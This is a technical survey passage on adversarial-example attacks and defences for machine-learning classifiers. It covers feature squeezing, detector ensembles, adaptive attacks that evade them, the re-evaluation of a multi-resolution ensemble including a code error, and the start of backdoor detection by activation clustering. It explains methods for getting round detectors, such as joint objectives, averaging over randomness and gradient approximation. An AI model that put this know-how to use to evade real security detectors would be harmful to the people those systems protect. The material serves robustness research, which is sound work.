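For the fragile attack, the first two lists differ by 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.40. This is above a typical threshold of about 0.31, so the detector flags the image. The detector only measures whether the answers agree, so the sturdy attack passes even though all three answers are wrong.

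Xu and colleagues detected 98% of attacked images on MNIST and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary images. They tested eleven kinds of attack, all static. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives an accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee anything against an adaptive attacker.

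### Attacking the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Feature squeezing was a good test case because its two parts were chosen to complement each other and an early version had reached 99.74% accuracy on an even mix of clean images and images perturbed by static attacks.

They sampled 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and looked for small perturbations that survived the squeezing. Smoothing was easy to attack because they could treat the filter as one more layer of the network. Rounding was harder because it leaves almost no gradient to follow (gradient masking). They therefore optimised the unrounded image and checked after each step whether the rounded version also fooled the classifier. They repeated this from several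 random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

The attack succeeded on every image, against each part and against the combined detector. The table gives the average distortion, meaning the length of the perturbation when colour values run from 0 to 1:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (one bit on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
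| Smoothing (3 × 3 pixels on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing did not make attacks harder. On MNIST, the combined detector forced the attacker to use 23% more distortion than colour reduction alone did. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered images. No threshold could catch most of those attacks without also flagging a large share of unaltered images.

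In the CIFAR-10 column, beating the combined detector took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone. It should take at least as much, because an image that passes the combined detector will nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction must have missed smaller perturbations, so all of these figures are best read as upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs.

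He and colleagues call even the largest distortions small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 1% of its range. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 changes each pixel by 17% of its range. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that people begin to notice something wrong with the digits at 3.81. The largest MNIST distortion exceeds that level, so squeezing did help the defender there.

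An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, did not adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack to the squeezing. They only raised its confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's raw score must exceed the others. On MNIST, none of the attacks got past the detector at a setting of 10, the value in the original tests, but 64% did at 30 and 87% at 40. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 32% at 10 to 96% at 50. The high detection rates had depended partly on testing with attacks that fooled the classifier by a modest margin. Knowing about the detector still seems to let an attacker use smaller perturbations, since those on CIFAR-10 at a setting of 50 had an average length of 1.42, more than twice what He and colleagues needed against a similar detector.

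### One objective for the classifier and every detector

An adaptive attack on a classifier with a detector puts everything the attacker wants into one quantity:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ L(x + δ, t) + max(0, s(x + δ) − τ) ]

The distortion term and the penalty L for failing to produce the attacker's chosen wrong label t come from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last term is new. It uses the detector's score s and threshold τ, and is positive when the detector would flag the image and zero otherwise. The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to success relative to distortion. With more detectors, the attacker adds one such term for each.

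Some geometry shows why the extra terms may cost little. Close to the image, treat every score as a straight line. Suppose the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier would also raise the detector's score. The attacker can remove the part of it that raises the score and lengthen the rest to make up for the loss. The new perturbation is longer by a factor of

1 / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the direction that fools the classifier and the direction that alarms the detector. At 60 degrees the attacker pays 15% more distortion, and at 30 degrees twice as much. The attack becomes impossible only if the two directions coincide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 directions, and three detectors block at most three of them. Real scores curve, so a detector can do better than this, but it has to respond to nearly everything that fools the classifier, and adding more detectors doesn't ensure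 that.

He and colleagues tested this on two more combinations. The first was an ensemble for MNIST, with one general network that classified all ten digits and twenty specialists that each classified only some of them. One specialist, for example, covered the digits that attacks most often confuse with "3", and another covered the rest. The system was fully confident only when the general network and every specialist that covered the digit agreed, so the attacker's objective had a misclassification term for each of those networks. For every image, the attack made them all agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, at an average distortion of 2.50.

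He et al. report that 2.50 is 81% above the undefended figure of 1.38. The true increase is probably smaller, because 1.38 appears to come from attacks that counted as successful if they produced any wrong digit. Carlini and Wagner needed 2.05 to produce a chosen wrong digit on a different undefended network, and 2.50 is only 22% above that.

The second combination joined three detectors that researchers had designed independently. One was a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Another did the same using the classifier's inner layers. The third measured how densely the training examples cluster around an image's activations in the last hidden layer. The system flagged an image if any of the three detectors did. Evading all three at once on CIFAR-10 raised the distortion needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

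He and colleagues suspected that this happened because attacks on one detector transferred to the others. Attacks built against the image-reading network alone also got past the layer-reading one 43% of the time, and the reverse happened 51% of the time. Attacks on either network passed the density detector more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence of transfer because that detector hardly works on CIFAR-10. Attacks on the density detector passed the other two only about a fifth of the time. The detectors shared only some weaknesses, but an attacker who optimised against all three could still evade them all on many images.

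A defender could respond by using many more defences and making them as different as possible. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) did this for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes. It trained 22 networks, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation, shifting or compression, and let them vote. The fully informed attacker also superimposed perturbations, adding them for one network after another until enough networks were wrong. When the total perturbation was limited to 5% of the image's length, 7.4% of the attacks fooled the vote, and at a limit of 27.5%, 71.8% did. Each attack at the higher limit took 34 seconds to compute, about 170 times as long as an attack on the unprotected network. That delay would hinder only an attacker who needs a great many perturbed images.

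### Ten detectors against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the three that He and colleagues combined. They tested each against up to three attackers. The first did not adapt its attack to the detector, the second knew everything about the detector, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy on other data.

Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker, mostly because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against the second, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added more but only on simple images. Five examples:

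| What the detector examined | Static attacker | Fully informed attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The image, with a second network | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: always evaded, distortion 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Inner layers, with a second network | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: evaded, distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of training examples nearby | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded, distortion 2.05 → 3.81 |
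| Consistency when random units are switched off | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% evaded, MNIST distortion 2.05 → 3.68 |
| The image after blurring | MNIST: 80% of attacks undone | No increase in distortion |

Carlini and Wagner found that another detector relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset. The detector used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset, and it looked for unusual weights on the least variable patterns. Attacked digits had such weights because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, and the attacks had slightly brightened the frame. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the frame unchanged, and the difference between clean and attacked images vanished on CIFAR-10, which has no such frame.

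Another detector was a chain of classifiers that accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. It had worked well against an old attack. Against a stronger one, the first classifier caught 62% of attacked MNIST images and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. The whole chain had a false-positive rate of 92%.

The best of the ten detectors switched off random units in the network, ran the image through it thirty times and flagged images whose answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced the failure to their objective, whose value changed by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no constant could balance success against distortion. They replaced it with a sum of penalties over many randomly thinned copies of the network, and 98% of the new attacks evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10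 these attacks needed about five times the usual distortion, though people still could not see it. They considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

Attackers often needed only partial knowledge of a detector to evade it. Attacks built on a copy of one MNIST detector, trained on separate data, fooled the original 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked designers to attack their own detectors with full knowledge of how they work, to test on more than MNIST, and to report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean images.

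Later work did not always follow this advice. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) built ENAD, which feeds the scores of three detectors at four layers of a network into a logistic regression. One detector measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for its class, another measures how the distances to its nearest neighbours grow, and the third checks whether it falls outside a boundary drawn around the training examples. The detectors often caught different attacks, so combining them should help. ENAD was the best method in 21 of 24 settings, covering every combination of two networks, three datasets and four static attacks.

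Those tests used the same kind of attack to train the detector and to evaluate it. In one setting, with a single-step attack for training and a high-confidence version of Carlini–Wagner for testing, ENAD and its three components all failed. Craighero and colleagues discuss that experiment under the heading of adaptive attacks, but the attacker targets only the classifier, much as in Sharma and Chen's test. They also argue that one of the three scores is hard to differentiate, which would make the whole ensemble hard to attack. Rounding posed the same difficulty for He and colleagues, who got past it by checking candidates as they went.

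### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), which NIST's taxonomy cites, proves that a good classifier can be built from any good detector. Detection is therefore not much easier than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a detector is robust on a photograph x up to distance ε. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that for every image within ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Now an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

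1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The image it finds has the right label, because every image in the search is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

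Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. Letting a model reject inputs therefore at most doubles the size of attack it can withstand.

Both results assume unlimited computation. The second step searches a space of thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector far better than any practical classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody has found a way to turn extra computation into robustness, whereas growing evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits it. The construction needs no extra data. A detector reported to be robust up to ε should be as surprising as a classifier reported to be robust up to ε/2.

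Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. For example, the feature-squeezing results on ImageNet implied at least 67% robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5, when the best classifier had 54%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against static attacks, but even an adaptive test could give implausible results. One detector's designers had attacked it adaptively on CIFAR-10, and their figures implied 56% robust accuracy at a perturbation length where the best classifier had 10%, so their attack was probably too weak.

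Certificates offer some support for the factor of two, because they don't depend on the strength of any particular attack. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy when each colour value could change by 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at twice that change, 8/255.

### Three layers for network traffic

Designers still propose stacks of weak detectors. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) describe IDS-Anta++, a three-layer system that classifies records of network connections as harmless or malicious. They argue that an attacker would have to get past each layer independently.

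The first layer is an isolation forest, a collection of random trees built from clean traffic. Each tree picks a feature at random, such as the length of a connection, and splits the records at a random value. It then splits each part again, and so on until every record is alone. Unusual records end up alone after few splits. The usual score is

2^(−h/c)

where h is the number of splits a record needs, averaged over the trees, and c is the average for a sample of that size. With 256 records per tree, c is about 10.2. A record that is alone after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. (Zaman and Shahzad use a reversed scale, on which low scores are anomalous.) IDS-Anta++ labels any anomalous record malicious without consulting the other layers.

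The second layer applies feature squeezing's smoothing filter to tabular data, replacing each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, but the columns of a traffic record have no natural order, so the filter may replace one quantity with an unrelated one. The third layer takes a vote among six models of different kinds, including a neural network and three methods based on decision trees.

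Zaman and Shahzad tested the system with two attacks. One took a single gradient step against the neural network, and the other estimated gradients by querying the random forest. Both were static, because neither accounted for the screening, the smoothing or the vote. On the main dataset, accuracy under attack was 72.0% for the undefended neural network and 84.5% for IDS-Anta++. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% of the starting value, which the paper wrongly reports as 17.4 percentage points.

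Two simple models with no defence at all did better than the full system. The published scores make it possible to see why. In every row, the accuracy, precision and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) match a test on 200 records, 173 of one class and 27 of the other, with these counts:

| System under attack | Accuracy | Larger class right, of 173 | Smaller class right, of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
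| Neural network | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 162 | 2 |
| Vote | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| IDS-Anta++ | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 172 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |

The support vector machine had the highest accuracy because it gave every record the same label. IDS-Anta++ gained accuracy in nearly the same way and misclassified every record in the smaller class. It therefore either missed every attack or raised a false alarm on every harmless connection, depending on whether the smaller class was malicious or harmless traffic. On a second dataset, IDS-Anta++ had an accuracy of 89.5% under attack, compared with 94.0% for several undefended models. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the loss to harmless traffic that the first layer flagged.

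Zaman and Shahzad leave adaptive attacks to future work. In a test of such attacks, the attacker would optimise a joint objective, with one term for the isolation score and one for each of the six models, and would apply the smoothing filter during the search. Zaman and Shahzad count the trees' lack of a useful gradient as protection, but an attacker could train a differentiable copy of the system, or move the record's features towards values that are common in clean traffic, which the isolation forest is unlikely to flag. The test would also have to report missed attacks and false alarms separately, since neither could be seen from the accuracy reported here.

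### How far traffic restricts the attacker

A defender might reply that experiments on images exaggerate the danger to a computer network. An attacker can set every pixel freely, but a malicious connection must still work after it is altered. Packet counts must be whole numbers, and many features depend on each other. An attacker can't change the average packet size, for instance, without changing the number of packets or bytes. Some changes also go only one way. An attacker can usually pad or delay packets but can't drop data that the attack needs. Tramèr's proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions, so it doesn't carry over directly to one-way changes.

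These restrictions could leave an attacker with far fewer than 3,072 directions to work with. But they don't support the results for IDS-Anta++, because Zaman and Shahzad describe no such restrictions on their attacks. The single-step attack changed the features regardless of whether a real connection could have the resulting values. A realistic attacker would have less freedom to change the features but could search much harder.

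Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tested restricted attacks on sensor readings and on records from electric-vehicle chargers. The attacker could alter only continuous quantities and had to keep them within valid ranges. It had no access to the target model, so it computed the changes on a small neural network. On the charging data, a random forest detected 91% of anomalies before the attack, 83% when the attacker could change values by up to 0.11, and 74% at 0.21. Two gradient-boosted tree models of the kinds that IDS-Anta++ uses lost about as much, and a neural network lost less. So gradient attacks transferred to tree models even under these restrictions. But the restrictions were looser than those on working network traffic, because the attacker didn't have to keep the features consistent with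 each other.

Attackers also face one less restriction with network traffic than with images. A perturbed photograph has to look normal to a person, which is why researchers measure distortion. Few people look at individual connection records, so an attacker can make large changes as long as the connection still serves its purpose.

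## A multi-resolution ensemble and its re-evaluation

Liang and Samavi took votes from fifty trained networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) instead used a single image classifier and took a prediction from each of its layers as a vote. The paper reported robust accuracy close to or above the best then known, without training on attacked images. A second group then removed most of that accuracy with an adaptive attack, although the first version of this re-evaluation contained an error that overstated the drop.

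### How the defence works

The defence first makes four copies of each photograph. It keeps one copy of a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image at full resolution and shrinks the others to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise, enlarges the smaller copies to full size and adds more noise. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies as a single input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

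They then attached a small linear classifier to each layer of the network to predict the label from that layer's activations. When they attacked the final layer of an ordinary network, most earlier layers' predictions stayed nearly as accurate as before. For example, when the final layer labelled an image of a dog "car", classifiers on earlier layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers also did most of their harm near the targeted layer. The layers therefore looked like ensemble members with different weaknesses, although each attack was designed to fool only one layer.

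The last part, CrossMax, combines the layers' scores in a way that stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. Its favourite class now has a score of 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

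Here is an invented example with five layers, in which an attacker has fooled the last layer. Each cell gives the scores for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield":

| Layer | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −3, −2 |
| 3 | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −4 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 1 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 5 | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −19 | −20, 0, −18 |

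The average raw scores are 3.4, 5.6 and 1.0, so an ordinary ensemble would output "speed limit" because of layer 5 alone. The third-highest scores after step 2 are 0, −2 and −3, so CrossMax outputs "stop". Raising layer 5's score for "speed limit" from 20 to 200 would not change CrossMax's output.

A plain median would also get this example right. But when Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separate networks and attacked them at a bound of 4/255, the median alone had 4% robust accuracy, compared with 22% with both subtractions. Doing the subtractions in the reverse order gave 0%.

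### Why its designers expected robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in its setting for randomised models. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 41% with the multi-resolution input alone, 53% with the layers combined by CrossMax, and 72% with three such ensembles combined. The best adversarially trained model on the public leaderboard had 74%. On CIFAR-100, three combined ensembles reached 48%, compared with 43% for the leaderboard's best model.

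Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had a more general reason for confidence, their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Perturbations against ordinary classifiers look like noise. When they allowed large perturbations against their own model, the attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain by adding a dark outline. Starting from a plain grey square, it produced recognisable pictures of the target class. If the only way to make the model classify an image as an apple is to draw an apple, a change of 3% should rarely be enough.

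The pictures also seemed to show that an attacker could easily follow the model's gradients. This mattered because many earlier defences had only appeared robust by masking their gradients.

### Two signs of gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when the gradient at an image is a poor guide to the nearby perturbations that would fool the classifier. Defensive distillation and rounding colour values both had this effect. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs of gradient masking in the multi-resolution ensemble.

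They first examined the shape of the loss by moving an image in small steps along two directions, one of which led to a known adversarial perturbation, and plotting the loss at each point. The surface was covered in spikes, so an attack that climbs it step by step would keep getting stuck. When they held the random noise and shifts constant, the surface became much smoother, which showed that most of the spikes came from the randomness.

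The other sign came from a test of the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, had devised a task on which any sound attack should succeed. For each photograph, the tester keeps the whole network except its last layer and draws random perturbations, some well inside the permitted bound and some exactly at its edge. She then trains a new last layer to answer 0 for the unaltered photograph and the inner perturbations, and 1 for those at the edge. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every perturbation drawn at the edge is a successful attack, so at least one exists. The tester also runs a purely random search with a similar number of queries to check that the task isn't too easy.

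In the test used by Zimmermann and colleagues, an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of photographs. The original attack failed this test in eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they examined. One attack succeeded on only 4% of photographs, and the defence it was used to evaluate had a reported robust accuracy of 60%. After they fixed a fault in the attack code and added more steps, the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had relied on succeeded 60% of the time, which is below the 95% threshold.

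CrossMax probably contributes to the masking, as the example above shows. When at least three layers rank "stop" first, its final score is exactly 0, however large their lead. A small change to the image then has no effect on that score, so the gradient doesn't help the attacker lower it. The final score for "speed limit" depends only on layer 1, which supplies the third-highest value. An attacker who follows the gradient would target only that layer until another supplied the third-highest value, whereas with a plain average she would target all five at once.

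Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for this problem. They replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average in a CIFAR-100 model and attacked it again, expecting its robustness to collapse if CrossMax had been masking gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 58% to 39%, which they considered too small a drop to indicate masking. But both versions kept the random noise and shifts, which can hide perturbations even without CrossMax. A better check is to compute perturbations on the averaging version and test them on the CrossMax version.

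### What each step of the new attack contributed

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its designers' public code. This gave them a single network with combined layers, not the unreleased combination of three, so the accuracy they started from was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 rather than 72%. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset at the same bound of 8/255 and averaged the results over ten runs. Each row after the plain attack adds something to the row above it:

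| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Even the plain attack did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it cope with the randomness.

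For the next row, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations with CrossMax removed, then tested them on the complete defence. These perturbations cut robust accuracy by more than a third on both datasets, but they should have failed if CrossMax had made the classifier truly robust.

Averaging over a defence's randomness is usually called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Suppose r stands for one random draw of the noise and shifts. At each step, the attacker makes n draws and follows the average gradient:

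g = (1/n) · [∇ℓ(y, x + δ, w, r₁) + … + ∇ℓ(y, x + δ, w, rₙ)]

Averaging over n draws shrinks the part of the gradient that varies between draws by a factor of √n, so 100 draws reduce it to about a tenth. The part that all draws share remains, and the attacker can use it to fool the classifier on average. In the table, averaging seems to add only five points on CIFAR-10, but its full contribution is probably larger because the last row also increases the number of draws, to as many as 100. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit beyond 100 draws.

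The final attack used up to 400 steps and 40,000 gradient computations per image. The plain attack had 500 steps, so the attacks in between presumably had fewer. With only 100 images, the standard error on 11% is about three points. However, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had separately built another attack, which began with perturbations three times the permitted size and gradually shrank them to the bound. It left accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two attacks combined left 10.9% and 13.6%.

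### The error in the first attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, reported that robust accuracy fell nearly to zero. Fort tried to reproduce this result in late 2024 and could not. He then examined the attack code and found that its perturbations were too large. He published the details in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

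The attack ran in rounds. Within each round, the code kept the perturbation to 8/255, but it measured this from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes accumulated. When Fort ran the code, the total was about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three and 31/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255, or 63% of each colour value's range. In one image that Fort printed, the perturbation had reached 83/255 and was clearly visible.

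Zhang agreed with Fort's assessment by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later. The revised paper opens with a notice of the error, thanks Fort for finding it, and adds the separate attack by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. All figures in the table above come from this revision.

Fort concludes that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks but keeps "non-trivial" robustness, well above what the first version reported. In his preliminary test, a different, stronger model that used all 54 layers kept more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original paper overclaimed and that the defence is not highly robust. Both conclusions can be right, since 11–14% is more than zero but far less than 48–62%.

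Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people made the same choices as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Two images are weak evidence, and a short list of answers makes mistakes more likely. Attacks that also change which class people see can't explain most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leading adversarially trained model kept about 74% accuracy at the same bound, so the correct class must still be recognisable in most attacked images.

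The pictures of apples and mountains were therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they seemed. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful perturbations were easy to interpret, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others were not. Many robust models have interpretable gradients, but such gradients do not guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution method is useful for visualising models and generating images.

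The error also led them to recommend a simple check on attacks. One program saves the final attacked images to disk. A separate program loads them, measures their distance from the original photographs and runs them through the unmodified defence. This would have caught the excess, because the second program measures the distance from the originals regardless of how many rounds produced the images.

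### The same failures in earlier defences

Carlini and Tramèr had seen most of these problems before. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, which hardly anyone did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. Three of them were ensembles, tested on CIFAR-10:

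| Ensemble | How the members differ | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-correcting codes | Each network learns a different two-way split of the classes | 57% at a bound of 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| Ensemble diversity | Training rewards networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes | 48% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Networks store their numbers at different precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

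The ensemble-diversity result depended mainly on an attack that stopped too early, after 10 steps. Making each step three times as large lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of search lowered it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, by averaging the networks' probabilities and attacking the average. Zhang and colleagues later did much the same with CrossMax.

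The closest precedent is ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a standard way to attack a defence that has a component without a usable gradient, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced. BPDA runs the component normally but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. In this case it skipped the reconstruction, which left ME-Net with 35% robust accuracy. Averaging over 40 random draws per step cut this to 15%. ME-Net's underlying classifier also had highly interpretable gradients.

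Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different one, but a wider choice of automatic attacks does help. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation and kept the best result for each image. When the bound applied to each colour value, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. They also found that changing the bound reordered nearly all the defences they ranked, so a lead at 8/255 may not hold at other sizes. Someone still has to study a defence like CrossMax to realise that removing one part makes the rest easier to attack.

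### Ensembles since the re-evaluation

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds an ensemble from shifted copies of one image. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies. The network computes features for each copy, realigns them and averages them. The averaging is meant to cancel part of an adversarial perturbation, which should affect each copy differently.

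Their adaptive attacker knows every shift and computes gradients through all the copies. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 45.9% of images correctly under the worst of several attacks. The defence raised this to 53.7% against a static attacker and 51.0% against the adaptive one, so the adaptive attacker removed about three of the eight percentage points gained. Lao and colleagues give an AutoAttack result only for the static attacker. They also tested a network without adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to 65%, but they report no adaptive attack on it, and a gain that large is more likely to shrink under one.

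Lao and colleagues consider the memory needed for an adaptive attack a further protection, since attacking one larger photograph takes 10.6 gigabytes. Many graphics cards have that much, and an attacker with less could process the copies a few at a time.

*SAFER*, the method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), protects classifiers that keep adjusting to the images they receive. It kept about 73% accuracy when the attacker computed perturbations on a substitute model. It kept only a small advantage over the unprotected classifier when the attacker knew the defence and averaged over up to eight random draws per step. Zhang and colleagues were helped by using 100 draws, so using more than eight might remove that advantage too.

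Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, protect cameras in self-driving cars against printed patches that hide objects such as stop signs. For each video frame, their system generates new object detectors from random noise, gives each a different transformation of the image, and combines the results. They consider a weak attacker, who designs the patch against an ordinary detector, and a strong one, who knows the whole system except the random noise. They argue that an attacker can't obtain the current detectors in time to exploit them, but she may not need them, because she could generate detectors from her own noise and look for a patch that fools most of them. Running ten detectors all the time also cut the speed on one small onboard computer from 67 frames per second to 5, so Wu and colleagues added a mode that starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

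Randomised defences that use a single network face the same problem. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the leading adversarially trained model in 2024. It measured this with AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, using 20 draws per step, the kind of test Fort and Lakshminarayanan used. *DIGN* (2026) reports about 75.8% under a BPDA attack and 75.7% under a search that uses only the model's scores, averaged over 20 draws. Its BPDA attack turns off the noise while computing the perturbation and stops after 20 steps, whereas the attack on the ensemble-diversity defence kept improving until about 250 steps.

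## Finding poisoned training examples by their internal representations

The attacks described so far all alter the input to a trained model. When an attacker poisons the training data instead, the defender can look for the poison before anyone uses the model. Inspecting the raw data may not help much, because a poisoned photograph can differ from a clean one by a single pixel. Several defences therefore train a network on the suspect data and then examine how it represents each example.

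In the backdoored road-sign classifier, the examples labelled "speed limit" are either real speed-limit signs or stop signs with a white square. The network classifies both as speed-limit signs, but uses different features to do so. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations. The assumption that poisoned and clean examples of one class form separate groups inside the network later became known as latent separability.

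### Clustering the activations

Chen and colleagues run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer. Then, for each label, they compress the activations to ten numbers per example and split the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard method for grouping points by distance.

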